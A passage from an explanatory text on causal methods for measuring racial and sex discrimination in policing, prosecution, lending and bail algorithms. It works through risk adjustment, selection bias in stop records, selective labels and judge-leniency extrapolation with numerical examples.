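| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The kitchen-sink regression in the second row greatly reduces the disparity, even though Jung and colleagues left out hair and eye colour because they are obvious proxies for race. It adjusts for factors that officers recorded on their forms, such as "furtive movements", which was correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians).

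They also simulated 10 million stops in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. The simulated officers responded to the recorded circumstances, but in ways that didn't match the risk. Among equally risky people, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression on 100,000 of the stops gave estimates very close to these figures, while the kitchen-sink regression showed almost no difference.

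The kitchen-sink result correctly indicated that the simulated officers had not used race. Jung and colleagues call it biased because they want to measure unjustified disparate impact. Someone measuring the direct effect of race would prefer the kitchen-sink result here, although on real data it could still miss officers who used "furtive movements" as a pretext.

### What risk adjustment assumes

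Risk adjustment replaces many choices about individual variables with one large assumption, that risk is the only legitimate reason for the decision. Police might argue that frisks deter crime more effectively in some neighbourhoods, so Jung and colleagues also adjusted for location. This reduced the disparity for Hispanic pedestrians but hardly changed the one for Black pedestrians. They acknowledge that adding such variables can bring back included-variable bias. An auditor who adjusts a lender's decisions for neighbourhood, for example, would again risk hiding redlining.

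Risk is a mediator when earlier discrimination has affected it. If a bank's high interest rates cause one group to default more, comparing people with equal default risk will make later refusals to lend look justified. Estimates of risk may also be wrong, because the police learn whether someone has a weapon only if they frisk that person. Jung and colleagues found that the disparities in New York would persist even if some unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

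A single risk-adjusted figure can also hide differences between people in the same group. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low levels of risk, but less often at high levels. Which of the two groups was frisked more overall, after adjusting for risk, depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels. Officers frisked both groups more often than white pedestrians at every level.

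Grossman and colleagues prefer risk adjustment to comparing error rates, which groups people by what they eventually did rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. They imagine a judge who detains defendants with a 40% chance of violating the terms of release and frees those with a 10% chance. The judge applies this rule to two groups of 100 defendants, one with 30 high-risk defendants and the other with 40. Among defendants who would not violate the terms, the judge frees 78% of the first group and 69% of the second. The gap comes from the groups' different mixes of risk, a problem known as inframarginality. This is a good reason not to infer a biased rule from unequal error rates, although those rates still show which group bears more of the needless detentions.

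Grossman and colleagues then applied risk adjustment to about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. Large racial gaps in search rates remained among people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband, which was the only reason for a search that the researchers accepted. In a disparate-impact claim, such gaps suggest that a policy harms a group without justification, but they don't identify a better policy. The researchers also simulated a rule that officers search everyone whose estimated risk is above a chosen level. Some versions of this rule would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. They call the results suggestive, partly because officers on the street may not be able to follow a rule based on a complex statistical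 model.

In both states, the comparison starts with people the police had already stopped. The lower rate of weapons among Black and Hispanic pedestrians stopped in New York weakly suggests that officers had stopped them on less evidence. No adjustment among stopped pedestrians can measure the decision to stop them, because the files omit everyone the police did not stop.

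## Checking who never entered the records

The absence of people whom police did not stop can distort comparisons even among the people they did stop. Suppose that officers in a city see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people in similar circumstances. In each group, 100 of these encounters involve something serious, such as an assault. Officers stop everyone in the serious cases and use force in 20% of those stops. In minor cases, such as jaywalking, they stop Black people much more readily:

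| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases, stop | 100, force in 20 | 100, force in 20 |
| Minor cases, stop | 100, force in 2 | 500, force in 20 |
| Minor cases, no stop | 800 | 400 |
| Force per stop | 11% | 6.7% |
| Force per encounter | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Black people face force almost twice as often per encounter as white people, and twice as often in minor stops (4% against 2%). But an auditor who has only the stop records finds 40 uses of force in 600 stops of Black people (7%) and 22 in 200 stops of white people (11%), so officers appear to treat Black people more gently. The rate per stop is lower for Black people only because officers made 400 extra minor stops of them, few of which led to force.

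### The stop is a collider

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, draw a causal graph of this situation. In it, race affects whether an officer stops someone, and both race and the stop affect whether the officer uses force. The officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which the records omit, also affects both the stop and the use of force.

The stop is therefore a mediator between race and force, and also a collider, because race and suspicion both influence it. Race and suspicion may be unrelated among all the people officers see, but the white people they stop tend to be those who seemed more threatening, because officers don't stop the others. In the example, half of the stopped white people were involved in something serious, compared with a sixth of the stopped Black people.

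This bias differs from the omitted-variable bias of the previous section because the two groups in the example were alike when officers first saw them. Extra control variables help only if they capture what made the officer suspicious. Knox and colleagues doubt that officers' own reports can capture this, partly because officers have legal reasons to distort them.

To analyse the problem, they imagine replacing the civilian in an encounter with a comparable person of another race, while the place, the time and the person's conduct stay the same. They then sort encounters by what the police would do in each case. If officers in the example would stop a Black person wherever they would stop a white one, each group's 1,000 encounters consist of:

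- 200 in which they would stop a person of either race
- 400 in which they would stop only a Black person
- 400 in which they would stop nobody

Statisticians call such groups principal strata. All the recorded stops of white people belong to the first stratum, whereas those of Black people include both the first and second. Nobody can tell from the records which stratum a stop of a Black person belongs to, because that depends on what the officer would have done if the person had been white.

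### What the stop records can establish

Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Mandatory reporting: police use no force without a stop, and they record every stop in which they use it.
2. Monotonicity: police never stop a white person in circumstances in which they would let a minority person go.
3. Relative non-severity: on average, force is at least as likely in stops that police would make whatever the person's race as in stops that depend on race.
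4. Treatment ignorability: ignorability, as defined earlier, holds for both the stop and the use of force.

They acknowledge that the second assumption simplifies reality. For example, police may suspect a white person in a mostly Black neighbourhood of having come to buy drugs. Their results were similar when they dropped all stops for suspected drug deals. The fourth assumption is strong, and nobody can test it without data on people the police did not stop. They point out that every study of discrimination based on such records relies on this assumption, often without stating it.

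Let ρ be the share of recorded stops of Black people that the police would not have made if the person had been white. In the example it is 400 out of 600, or two-thirds. If all 600 people had been white, the police would have stopped 200 of them and used force on 11% of those, or 22 people. They actually used force on 40. The effect of race on the Black people whom police stopped is therefore 18 uses of force in 600 stops, or 3 percentage points. As a formula, with F(b) and F(w) for the rates of force per stop:

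Effect on stopped Black people = F(b) − F(w) + ρ × F(w)

This gives −4.3 + 7.3 = 3.0 points.

The average effect among everyone the police stopped, including white people, is harder to find. The auditor would need to know how often officers would have used force on the 200 stopped white people if they had been Black. Under the third assumption, the rate is at least 6.7%, the overall rate for stopped Black people. It is at most 20%, which would be the rate if all 40 uses of force against Black people had occurred in the 200 stops that didn't depend on race. The data therefore give only a range, with q for the share of stops that involve white people:

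Lower bound = F(b) − F(w) + ρ × F(w) × (1 − q)

Upper bound = lower bound + q × F(b) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The upper bound takes this form as long as F(b) is at most 1 − ρ. With q = 0.25, the average effect lies between 1.2 and 4.5 points. If ρ were zero, both bounds would equal the raw gap of −4.3 points, so an analyst who treats the raw gap as the effect of race assumes that race plays no part in stops.

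The records contain almost no information about ρ. Any value of ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 could have produced them, so the analyst has to get it from another source.

### The New York figures

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in 2019. They set ρ at 0.32 for Black civilians, using earlier work by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss to calculate the share of stops of Black people that differences in previous arrest rates could not explain. Another study comparing how often stops turned up evidence of a crime implied a value of at least 0.34.

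| | If race plays no part in stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black compared with white | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic compared with white | 0.4 | at least 13.0 |
| Black and Hispanic people handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Black and Hispanic people whom police laid hands on because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
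| Share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was due to race | 10% | 39% |

The corrected figures count all force used in a discriminatory stop as discriminatory, since there would have been no force without the stop. They therefore depend heavily on ρ, the share of stops that were discriminatory. If race accounts for 10% of the force before the correction, white people in comparable stops would have faced 90% as much. With ρ at 0.32, only 68% of the stops would have happened, which reduces the 90% to 61%, and the formula attributes the remaining 39% to race. Even if officers had used force equally often on everyone they stopped, it would attribute 32% to race. The reanalysis is strong evidence that the raw gap is a poor guide, but the 39% is only as reliable as the estimate of discriminatory stops.

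In February 2026, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo published a *Corrigendum* for a coding error that had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in their table of effects for Black civilians. The figure of 15.5 above probably comes from that table. The published estimates are correct for a ρ of 0.35, and using 0.32 changes them slightly but doesn't affect the conclusions.

The reanalysis also found a selection problem that Fryer had created. When he studied more severe kinds of force, he dropped every stop in which officers had used only a milder kind. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of the stops and 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues restored these stops and counted them as stops without severe force.

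### A second decision-maker

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that discrimination in an earlier decision need not prevent researchers from measuring discrimination in a later one. In their main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, which a prosecutor reads before deciding whether to press charges. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the suspect's race but before the prosecutor does. If the treatment is the prosecutor's perception of race, the arrest precedes the treatment, whether or not it was discriminatory. A researcher could in principle run an experiment that changes "white" to "Black" in the report after the arrest.

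They call their target quantity the second-stage sample average treatment effect. With C(b) for the decision the prosecutor would make on perceiving the suspect as Black, and C(w) for the decision on perceiving the suspect as white, it is:

Average of C(b) − C(w) among people the police arrested

Estimating the second-stage effect requires an assumption called subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose cases are alike on the recorded variables, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to C(b) and C(w). This is ordinary ignorability restricted to the people in the data. As with any adjustment, people of both races must also appear at every combination of the recorded variables. Under these two conditions, an analyst can estimate the second-stage effect by applying the adjustment formula from the previous section only to arrested people.

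Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated arrests in which both officers and prosecutors discriminated. The prosecutors saw only the suspect's race, criminal record and arrest report. When the analysis included all three, the estimates matched the true effect at every level of discrimination in arrests. When it left out the arrest report, the estimates were too low, because fewer of the arrested Black people had been committing a crime and the analysis could no longer adjust for this.

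By design, the second-stage effect excludes anything the officer did. In the simulation, officers also wrote more damaging reports about Black suspects. A prosecutor who believes these reports but otherwise treats everyone alike has a second-stage effect of zero.

They then analysed felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county. The comparison by race covers 25,918 arrests and the comparison by sex covers 34,871. They adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offences, the time and place, and other details of the case:

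| | Share charged | Adjusted gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |
| Men and women | 51% and 45% | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |

The data omit some things that prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence. A missing factor as informative as criminal history could not change the sign of the estimated effect of perceived race or sex, but one as informative as the alleged offences could change the sign for race. The study concludes that perceived race and sex have limited effects on charging in this county.

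Black residents may bear a heavy burden even if that conclusion is correct. Prosecutors charged people in 748 of the 1,637 drug possession cases, at almost the same rate for each race. Of those they charged, 62% were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say these decisions could have an unjustified disparate impact if prosecuting drug offences doesn't serve the community's goals.

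### The rejoinder

In August 2020, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied to early drafts of the paper in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, arguing that subset ignorability is much harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose that the groups are comparable when officers first see them and that police never stop people just for being white. Police would then make all their stops of white people whatever the person's race, while their stops of Black people would also include discriminatory ones. Subset ignorability requires the stopped white people and the stopped Black people to have the same average potential for force, which happens only if officers are exactly as violent in discriminatory stops as in the others. In the reply's example, officers would have to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault.

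If the groups also differ from the start, the assumption can hold only if the bias from those differences exactly cancels the bias from selection. They call these "knife-edge" conditions and say they almost never occur. This is the same faithfulness argument as in the earlier example of the two lenders.

But there can be a reason for the balance. In the simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, the prosecutor knows about the encounter only from the file. Whatever made the officer suspicious can therefore influence the charge only through the file, and an analyst who has the whole file can account for that influence. Knox and colleagues accept that the estimate is unbiased if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions, but they don't find that assumption credible when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force.

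In the later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues partly accept this position. They describe measuring discrimination by a single decision-maker as challenging, particularly in officers' use of force, because it is hard to imagine changing an officer's perception of race halfway through an encounter. The two groups therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Subset ignorability is much more plausible for a prosecutor who works from a file than for an officer in the street.

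### Disagreements about the target and about the assumptions

Part of the dispute is about which quantity to measure. In the example with 2,000 encounters, four figures are all correct:

| Black minus white | Value | What the auditor needs besides the stop records |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in force per stop | −4.3 points | Nothing |
| Second-stage effect among everyone stopped | 1.5 points | The seriousness of each case, if nothing else matters |
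| Effect on stopped Black people, including the stop | 3.0 points | The share of stops that depended on race |
| Effect per encounter, including the stop | 1.8 points | The number of encounters in each group |

The second-stage effect, which measures how officers treat people after stopping them, is zero in serious cases and 2 points in minor ones. Minor cases make up three-quarters of all stops, so the average is 1.5 points. The next two figures also include force that would not have happened without a discriminatory stop. A police department that wants to retrain officers in the use of force needs the second-stage effect, but it would miss most of the problem if it used that figure to decide whether to cut back on minor stops.

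Gaebler and colleagues say their quantity has the same notation as what Knox and colleagues call the controlled direct effect. Knox and colleagues see little use for it in policing, because it depends on how much force officers would have used on people they would never have stopped. Gaebler and colleagues consider it close to the legal idea of disparate treatment. More data would not settle this disagreement, since both quantities are well defined and serve different purposes.

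Gaebler and colleagues also argue that every starting point is affected by earlier selection. An analysis that begins with everyone the police see omits the decision about where to send patrols, which may depend on a neighbourhood's racial make-up. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Even if everyone chose the second-stage effect, they would still disagree about assumptions. The estimate of 1.5 points is correct only if the use of force in minor cases is unrelated to which minor cases officers choose to stop. Officers stopped 100 of the 900 white people in minor cases and 500 of the 900 Black people. If they started with whoever looked most threatening, the 100 white people they stopped would have looked more threatening on average than the 500 Black people. Comparing force rates of 2% and 4% would then understate the discrimination, even though the records label all 600 cases as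 minor.

### Counting encounters

Both effects that include the stop are much easier to estimate when someone has counted the people the police saw. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, showed that the racial make-up of encounters is enough for a relative measure. Their causal risk ratio is the risk of force per encounter if everyone were Black, divided by the risk if everyone were white.

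Write S = 1 for a stop and F = 1 for force. Because police use no force without a stop, and assuming treatment ignorability, the risk for race a is:

P(F(a) = 1) = P(F = 1 | S = 1, A = a) × P(S = 1 | A = a)

The first factor comes from the stop records. The second, the chance that an encounter leads to a stop, is usually unknown, but Bayes' rule rewrites it as:

P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(A = a | S = 1) × P(S = 1)/P(A = a)

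When we divide the risk for Black people by the risk for white people, the overall stop rate P(S = 1) cancels out. What remains is:

Causal risk ratio = naive risk ratio × bias factor

The naive risk ratio is the rate of force per stop for Black people divided by the rate for white people. The bias factor is the ratio of Black to white people among stops, divided by the same ratio among encounters. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, minority civilians account for 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, so the bias factor is (0.8/0.2)/(0.25/0.75), or 12.

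In the example with 2,000 encounters, the naive ratio is 6.7/11, or 0.61. Police encountered equal numbers of Black and white people but stopped three times as many Black people, so the bias factor is 3 and the causal risk ratio is 1.8. This matches the ratio of the per-encounter rates, 4.0% and 2.2%. The calculation doesn't assume monotonicity or relative non-severity, so it still works if police sometimes stop people for being white.

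Using the New York stop data, Zhao and colleagues obtained a naive risk ratio of 1.29 for Black people compared with white people. No count of encounters exists, so they estimated their racial make-up from surveys:

| Source for the racial make-up of encounters | Causal risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Population survey, New York metropolitan area | 13.6 |
| National survey on contact with police | 32.3 |
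| The same survey, large metropolitan areas only | 16.7 |

Dividing these figures by 1.29 gives bias factors of about 11, 25 and 13, so nearly all of the estimated disparity comes from the surveys. The population survey counts residents, and the police survey covers the whole country and asks about stops rather than sightings. If patrols concentrate on Black neighbourhoods, Black people make up a larger share of encounters than of residents, so the estimates are too high.

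Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing stops with residents in each police precinct. The corrected ratio was almost always much larger than the naive ratio, and in several precincts it was above 30. Many of the highest ratios were in wealthy areas with few Black residents, where many of the people police encounter may live elsewhere. When the researchers assumed that 10% of encounters involved people from across the city, the extreme ratios shrank.

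The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Because the naive ratio is above 1, the causal ratio can fall to 1 only if Black people are a larger share of encounters than of stops, which would mean that police stop them less readily than white people. This assumes that encounters with Black and white people are otherwise comparable. The analysis had no data on visible behaviour. Zhao and colleagues say this may have led them to overestimate the effect, but they find it highly implausible that it explains the whole effect.

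They also warn against using the average effect among stopped people as a guide to the effect among everyone. They construct a case in which police discriminate against a minority in both stops and force, yet the average effect among stopped people has the opposite sign. The minority is 1% of the population, and police sometimes stop white people in circumstances where they would let a minority person go. Those white people greatly outnumber the stopped minority members, so they dominate the average.

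Knox and colleagues propose using speed cameras to count encounters on the roads. The cameras photograph passing cars whether or not police stop them, and researchers could use the number plates to link the cars to records of stops, tickets, searches and force. The cameras would also record most of what an officer can see before a stop, such as the driver's apparent race and the car's speed and condition. This would identify the effect per encounter and the effect on stopped minority drivers. It would not identify the second-stage effect, because the cameras would not capture the officer's mood and suspicion. Shootings are also too rare to study this way.

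Other researchers have looked for records that police did not select by race. Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops made in daylight with those made after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing who is driving. West studied accidents, which bring drivers to the attention of police without an officer choosing whom to stop.

An auditor with no outside data can still calculate a break-even point for the bias factor, which is the stop rate for Black people divided by the stop rate for white people. In the example, the naive ratio of 0.61 becomes 1 when the bias factor is 1.65. The auditor could report that Black people face more force per encounter if police are more than 1.65 times as likely to stop them as they are to stop white people. People who know how the police work can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

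### Algorithms that learn from selected records

The same selection affects any algorithm whose training records depend on an earlier decision. The two-stage model of Gaebler and colleagues fits hiring and college admission as well as it fits arrests. The problem here concerns people who never entered the data. Missing outcomes for people who are in the data, such as applicants whom a lender refused, are a different problem.

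Police records can bias models in opposite directions. In the example, each group had 100 serious cases per 1,000 encounters. A model trained on the stop records to predict whether a stopped person is involved in something serious will estimate a probability of 50% for white people and 17% for Black people. A model trained to predict how many recorded incidents each group will generate will estimate three times as many for Black people. Testing the models on more stop records would not expose either error, because the same decisions about whom to stop produced the training and test data.

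In hiring, the earlier decision may itself come from an algorithm. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are strong candidates. A first model forwards all the men but only the 50 strong women. A second model then recommends 40 of the strong men, 20 of the weaker men and 30 of the strong women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, of those forwarded | 60% | 60% |
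| Recommended, of strong candidates forwarded | 80% | 60% |
| Recommended, of all applicants | 60% | 30% |

The second model appears to satisfy demographic parity if the auditor has only its files. Comparing strong men with strong women shows a 20-point gap in its decisions. Across the full list of applicants, the two models together produce a 30-point gap. The employer probably has that list, but no police force has a list of everyone its officers have seen.

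The method of Gaebler and colleagues suits models better than police officers in one respect. A model can respond only to its inputs, so an auditor who has all of them knows that no unrecorded suspicion influenced the output. But if sex is not an input, the second-stage effect is zero by construction, like the direct effect at the engineering employer, even though the second model's decisions leave a 20-point gap between strong men and strong women. The second-stage effect is therefore often easy to identify for a model, but an auditor can learn little from it about how the whole process treats women.

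In medicine, people can be missing from the records without anyone having turned them away. Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 people with a disease, and that 200 of the cases in each group are severe. Everyone with the disease in group a goes to the hospital. Group b lives further away, so all 200 of its severe cases go but only 200 of its 800 mild ones do. In the hospital's records, the disease is severe in 20% of group a's patients and 50% of group b's. A model trained on these records will overestimate how ill people in group b are if a health service uses it to screen the general population, but 50% is the right figure if the hospital uses it only for patients who come in the same way. The auditor has to compare the people in the records with the people on whom the model will be used, which may require a survey of those who never went to the hospital.

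## Measuring error rates when outcomes are seen only for some people

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether the person would have repaid. Similarly, a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The data include all applicants or defendants, but outcomes only for those who were approved or released.

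With only the outcomes that a lender can see, the table from the first lending example becomes:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, defaulted | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 40 | 70 |
| True positive rate among people with known outcomes | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 60% |

The lender knows outcomes only for applicants who got loans, so it finds no gap in true positive rates, although the actual gap is 20 points. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted applicants is always zero, whatever the gap among all applicants. The lender can still calculate demographic parity and predictive parity, neither of which needs the outcomes of refused applicants.

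A lender might instead use a second model to predict what the refused applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues derived how errors in these predictions change the measured rate:

Measured true positive rate = actual rate × (1 − r × e/s)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refused, e is the predicted repayment rate of the refused applicants minus their actual rate, and s is the share of the whole group counted as repaying when predictions are used for the refused applicants. Suppose the second model predicts that 6 of the 70 refused applicants in group b would repay, when 16 would. Then r is 0.7, e is −10/70 and s is 0.3, so the measured rate is 60% × 1.33, or 80%. If the predictions for group a are right, the lender's figures show no gap, because the second model underestimates repayment among the refused applicants in group b.

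### A corrected model can stay unfair

Testing a new model on an old lender's approvals avoids the automatic zero, because the new model would refuse some of the people whom the old lender approved. But Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that a model can pass this test and still be unfair to the full population. These invented figures cover only applicants who would repay:

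| Credit score | Group a, all | Group a, approved by old lender | Group b, all | Group b, approved by old lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a developer sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalise true positive rates in the old lender's data. Approving high and medium scorers in group a gives a rate of 200 out of 300, or 67%. Approving only high scorers in group b gives 100 out of 150, also 67%. But among all applicants who would repay, the model approves 67% of group a and 33% of group b. The separate cutoffs created this gap, because both groups had the same scores and a single cutoff would have given them equal rates.

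Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The old lender accepted people with low scores from group a but not from group b, so the members of group b with known outcomes look better than the group as a whole. Kallus and Zhou proved that under this condition, equalising true positive rates in the selected data never favours group b and harms it at some cutoffs. The same can happen if the old lender was selective with both groups but more selective with one. The problem would not arise if selection had depended only on group, for instance if the old lender had approved a random half of group b.

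Their remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people the old lender rarely approved. It approved half of group b's medium scorers, so each one it approved counts twice. This lowers the measured rate for group b from 67% to 50%. The result is still above the true 33% because the old lender approved no low scorers, so there are no outcomes for them to reweight. The remedy also assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people alike on the recorded variables, approval is unrelated to repayment. That assumption fails if loan officers interviewed the medium scorers and approved the most reliable.

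Kallus and Zhou also trained a model on New York police stops to choose whom to search for weapons. They adjusted it so that, among people police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. After they weighted the stops to match the city's population by precinct and race, the figure was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These figures are rough because the researchers had to assume that stopped people resemble other residents of the same race and precinct in everything else the model uses, including the officers' reasons for suspicion.

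### Lenient judges reveal more outcomes

In bail courts, researchers can learn about detained defendants without assuming that the files contain everything the judge saw. New York City assigns bail judges to shifts by rotation, so whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge is largely a matter of chance. If one judge released everybody, researchers would see the outcomes of an almost random sample of defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, call this imaginary judge "supremely lenient" and use the trend among real judges to estimate the outcomes of the defendants that judge would release.

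Suppose that three judges hear equal numbers of similar cases:

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released, group a | Misconduct among those released, group b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 24% | 32% |
| 90% | 26% | 35% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 28% | 38% |

In group a, the misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, because more lenient judges also release riskier people. Extrapolating to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 28%. In group b, the misconduct rate rises by 3 points for every 10, which gives 38%. An auditor who pooled the released defendants in each group would find rates of 24% and 32%, which are too low for both groups and understate the difference between them.

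To get error rates for an algorithm, the auditor needs one more number for each group: the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The same method supplies it. For each judge, the auditor calculates this share among the people the judge released, and then extends the line to 100%. With m for the group's overall misconduct rate, j for the joint share just described, and t for the share of the group that the algorithm recommends releasing:

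Release rate among people who would commit misconduct = j/m

Release rate among people who would not = (t − j)/(1 − m)

The auditor can calculate t without knowing any outcomes.

### An 8-point gap in New York

Arnold and colleagues applied this method to 595,186 cases that 268 judges handled between 2008 and 2013. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on the released defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They then had it recommend releasing 73% of all defendants, the same share as the judges.

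| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (m) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release (j) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release recommended, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release recommended, among those who would not | about 85% | about 82% |

The first two rows are their estimates, and the others follow from the formulas. The last row treats the two groups as equal in size, which is nearly true. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, and weighting the two gaps by that share gives an overall gap of about 8 points between white and Black defendants with equal misconduct potential. The published figure is 7.9 points, or 76% of the 10.4-point raw gap in recommendations. The abstract of the 2020 working paper, also called *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, gives 8 points and 77%.

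Most of the gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. Among those who would not, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so an auditor who tested only equal opportunity might have cleared the algorithm. Arnold and colleagues count excess leniency toward white defendants who go on to offend as discrimination because the algorithm treats people with the same potential for misconduct differently, though one could object that this leniency isn't discrimination against Black defendants.

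In this case, selective labels caused little error. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. That may be partly because the judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. The error could be much larger for a lender that approves a fifth of its applicants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), the same researchers attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in the judges' release rates to discrimination.

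### Splitting the gap by input

An auditor who finds such a gap will want to know which inputs produce it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, answer this for linear risk scores, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Their formula is:

Gap = Σ Γ(k) × β(k), summed over all inputs k

Γ(k) is the average difference in input k between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and β(k) is the weight that the score gives to that input. With invented numbers:

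| Input | Difference, Γ | Weight, β | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 points |
| Previously missed a court date | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Drunk-driving charge | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.4 points |
| Aged over 40 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.2 points |
| Total | | | 1.4 points |

The drunk-driving charge lowers the score and is more common among white defendants, so it widens the gap. Estimating Γ requires the misconduct potential of all defendants, including those detained, so the researchers again extrapolated across judges.

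In the September 2024 draft, they applied the formula to a conventional score with 12 inputs, none of them race. Black defendants' scores were 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The raw difference in average scores was 3 points, so most of it remained after accounting for misconduct potential. Nearly all the inputs contributed to the remaining difference. For example, prior felony convictions raised the score and were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

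To remove the gap, they subtracted Γ from each Black defendant's inputs before training the model. In the invented example, a prior felony conviction would count as 0.92 for a Black defendant instead of 1, and having none would count as −0.08 instead of 0. A linear score built on the adjusted inputs cannot have this kind of gap.

The adjusted model also had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome. This improvement came from correcting for selective labels. That correction alone reduced the error by 12.5% and left the gap almost unchanged, so removing the gap made the model slightly less accurate. The researchers calculated these errors from the same extrapolated quantities that they used to train the corrected models, so if the extrapolation is wrong, the estimated improvement is wrong too.

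They consider the adjusted model's legal position unclear. A court might treat the unadjusted score as disparate impact, but the adjustment uses race explicitly, which might count as disparate treatment.

### How far to trust the judge comparison

New York judges can ask for particular shifts, so cases aren't randomly assigned to judges across the whole city. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared only cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics barely predicted how lenient their judge was. A joint test gave a p-value of 0.12 for all defendants and 0.09 for Black defendants. Both are compatible with random assignment, though not by a wide margin for Black defendants. Such a test can't check characteristics that weren't recorded.

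The method also assumes that judges influence misconduct only through their decision to release or detain. Some judges set bail where others would release the defendant without payment, and people with money at stake may be more likely to come back to court. Comparing judges would then mix the effect of whom they release with the effect of the conditions they set. But the method doesn't need a monotonicity assumption like the one in the study of police force, so a strict judge may release some people whom a lenient judge would detain.

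Extrapolation is a bigger concern because no New York judge releases every defendant, though some release 85% or more. In the example with three judges, the most lenient one releases 90 of every 100 defendants in group a, and about 23 of the 90 commit misconduct. The extrapolated rate of 28% for all 100 implies that 46% of the 10 detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The judges' records are also consistent with a share of 80%, as could happen if even the most lenient judge detains only very dangerous people, and the overall rate would then be 31%.

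Arnold and colleagues tried several curves, and their main findings were fairly stable. In their earlier study, the gap was 8.6 points with a straight line, 8.0 with a quadratic curve, and 7.9 with a method that fits the trend locally. In the later one, the conventional score's gap stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 points, but the gap for the model that corrected only for selection was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic curve. All the curves assume that the trend doesn't change abruptly beyond the most lenient judges.

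Even perfect extrapolation would recover only what the records would have contained if judges had released everyone. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrest has label bias, and "equal misconduct potential" doesn't mean equal conduct. The conventional score's gap was 1.1 points when the researchers counted only missed court dates as misconduct and 2.4 points when they counted only rearrests. This difference doesn't prove that rearrests are biased, because the two kinds of misconduct also differ in how common they are and what predicts them.

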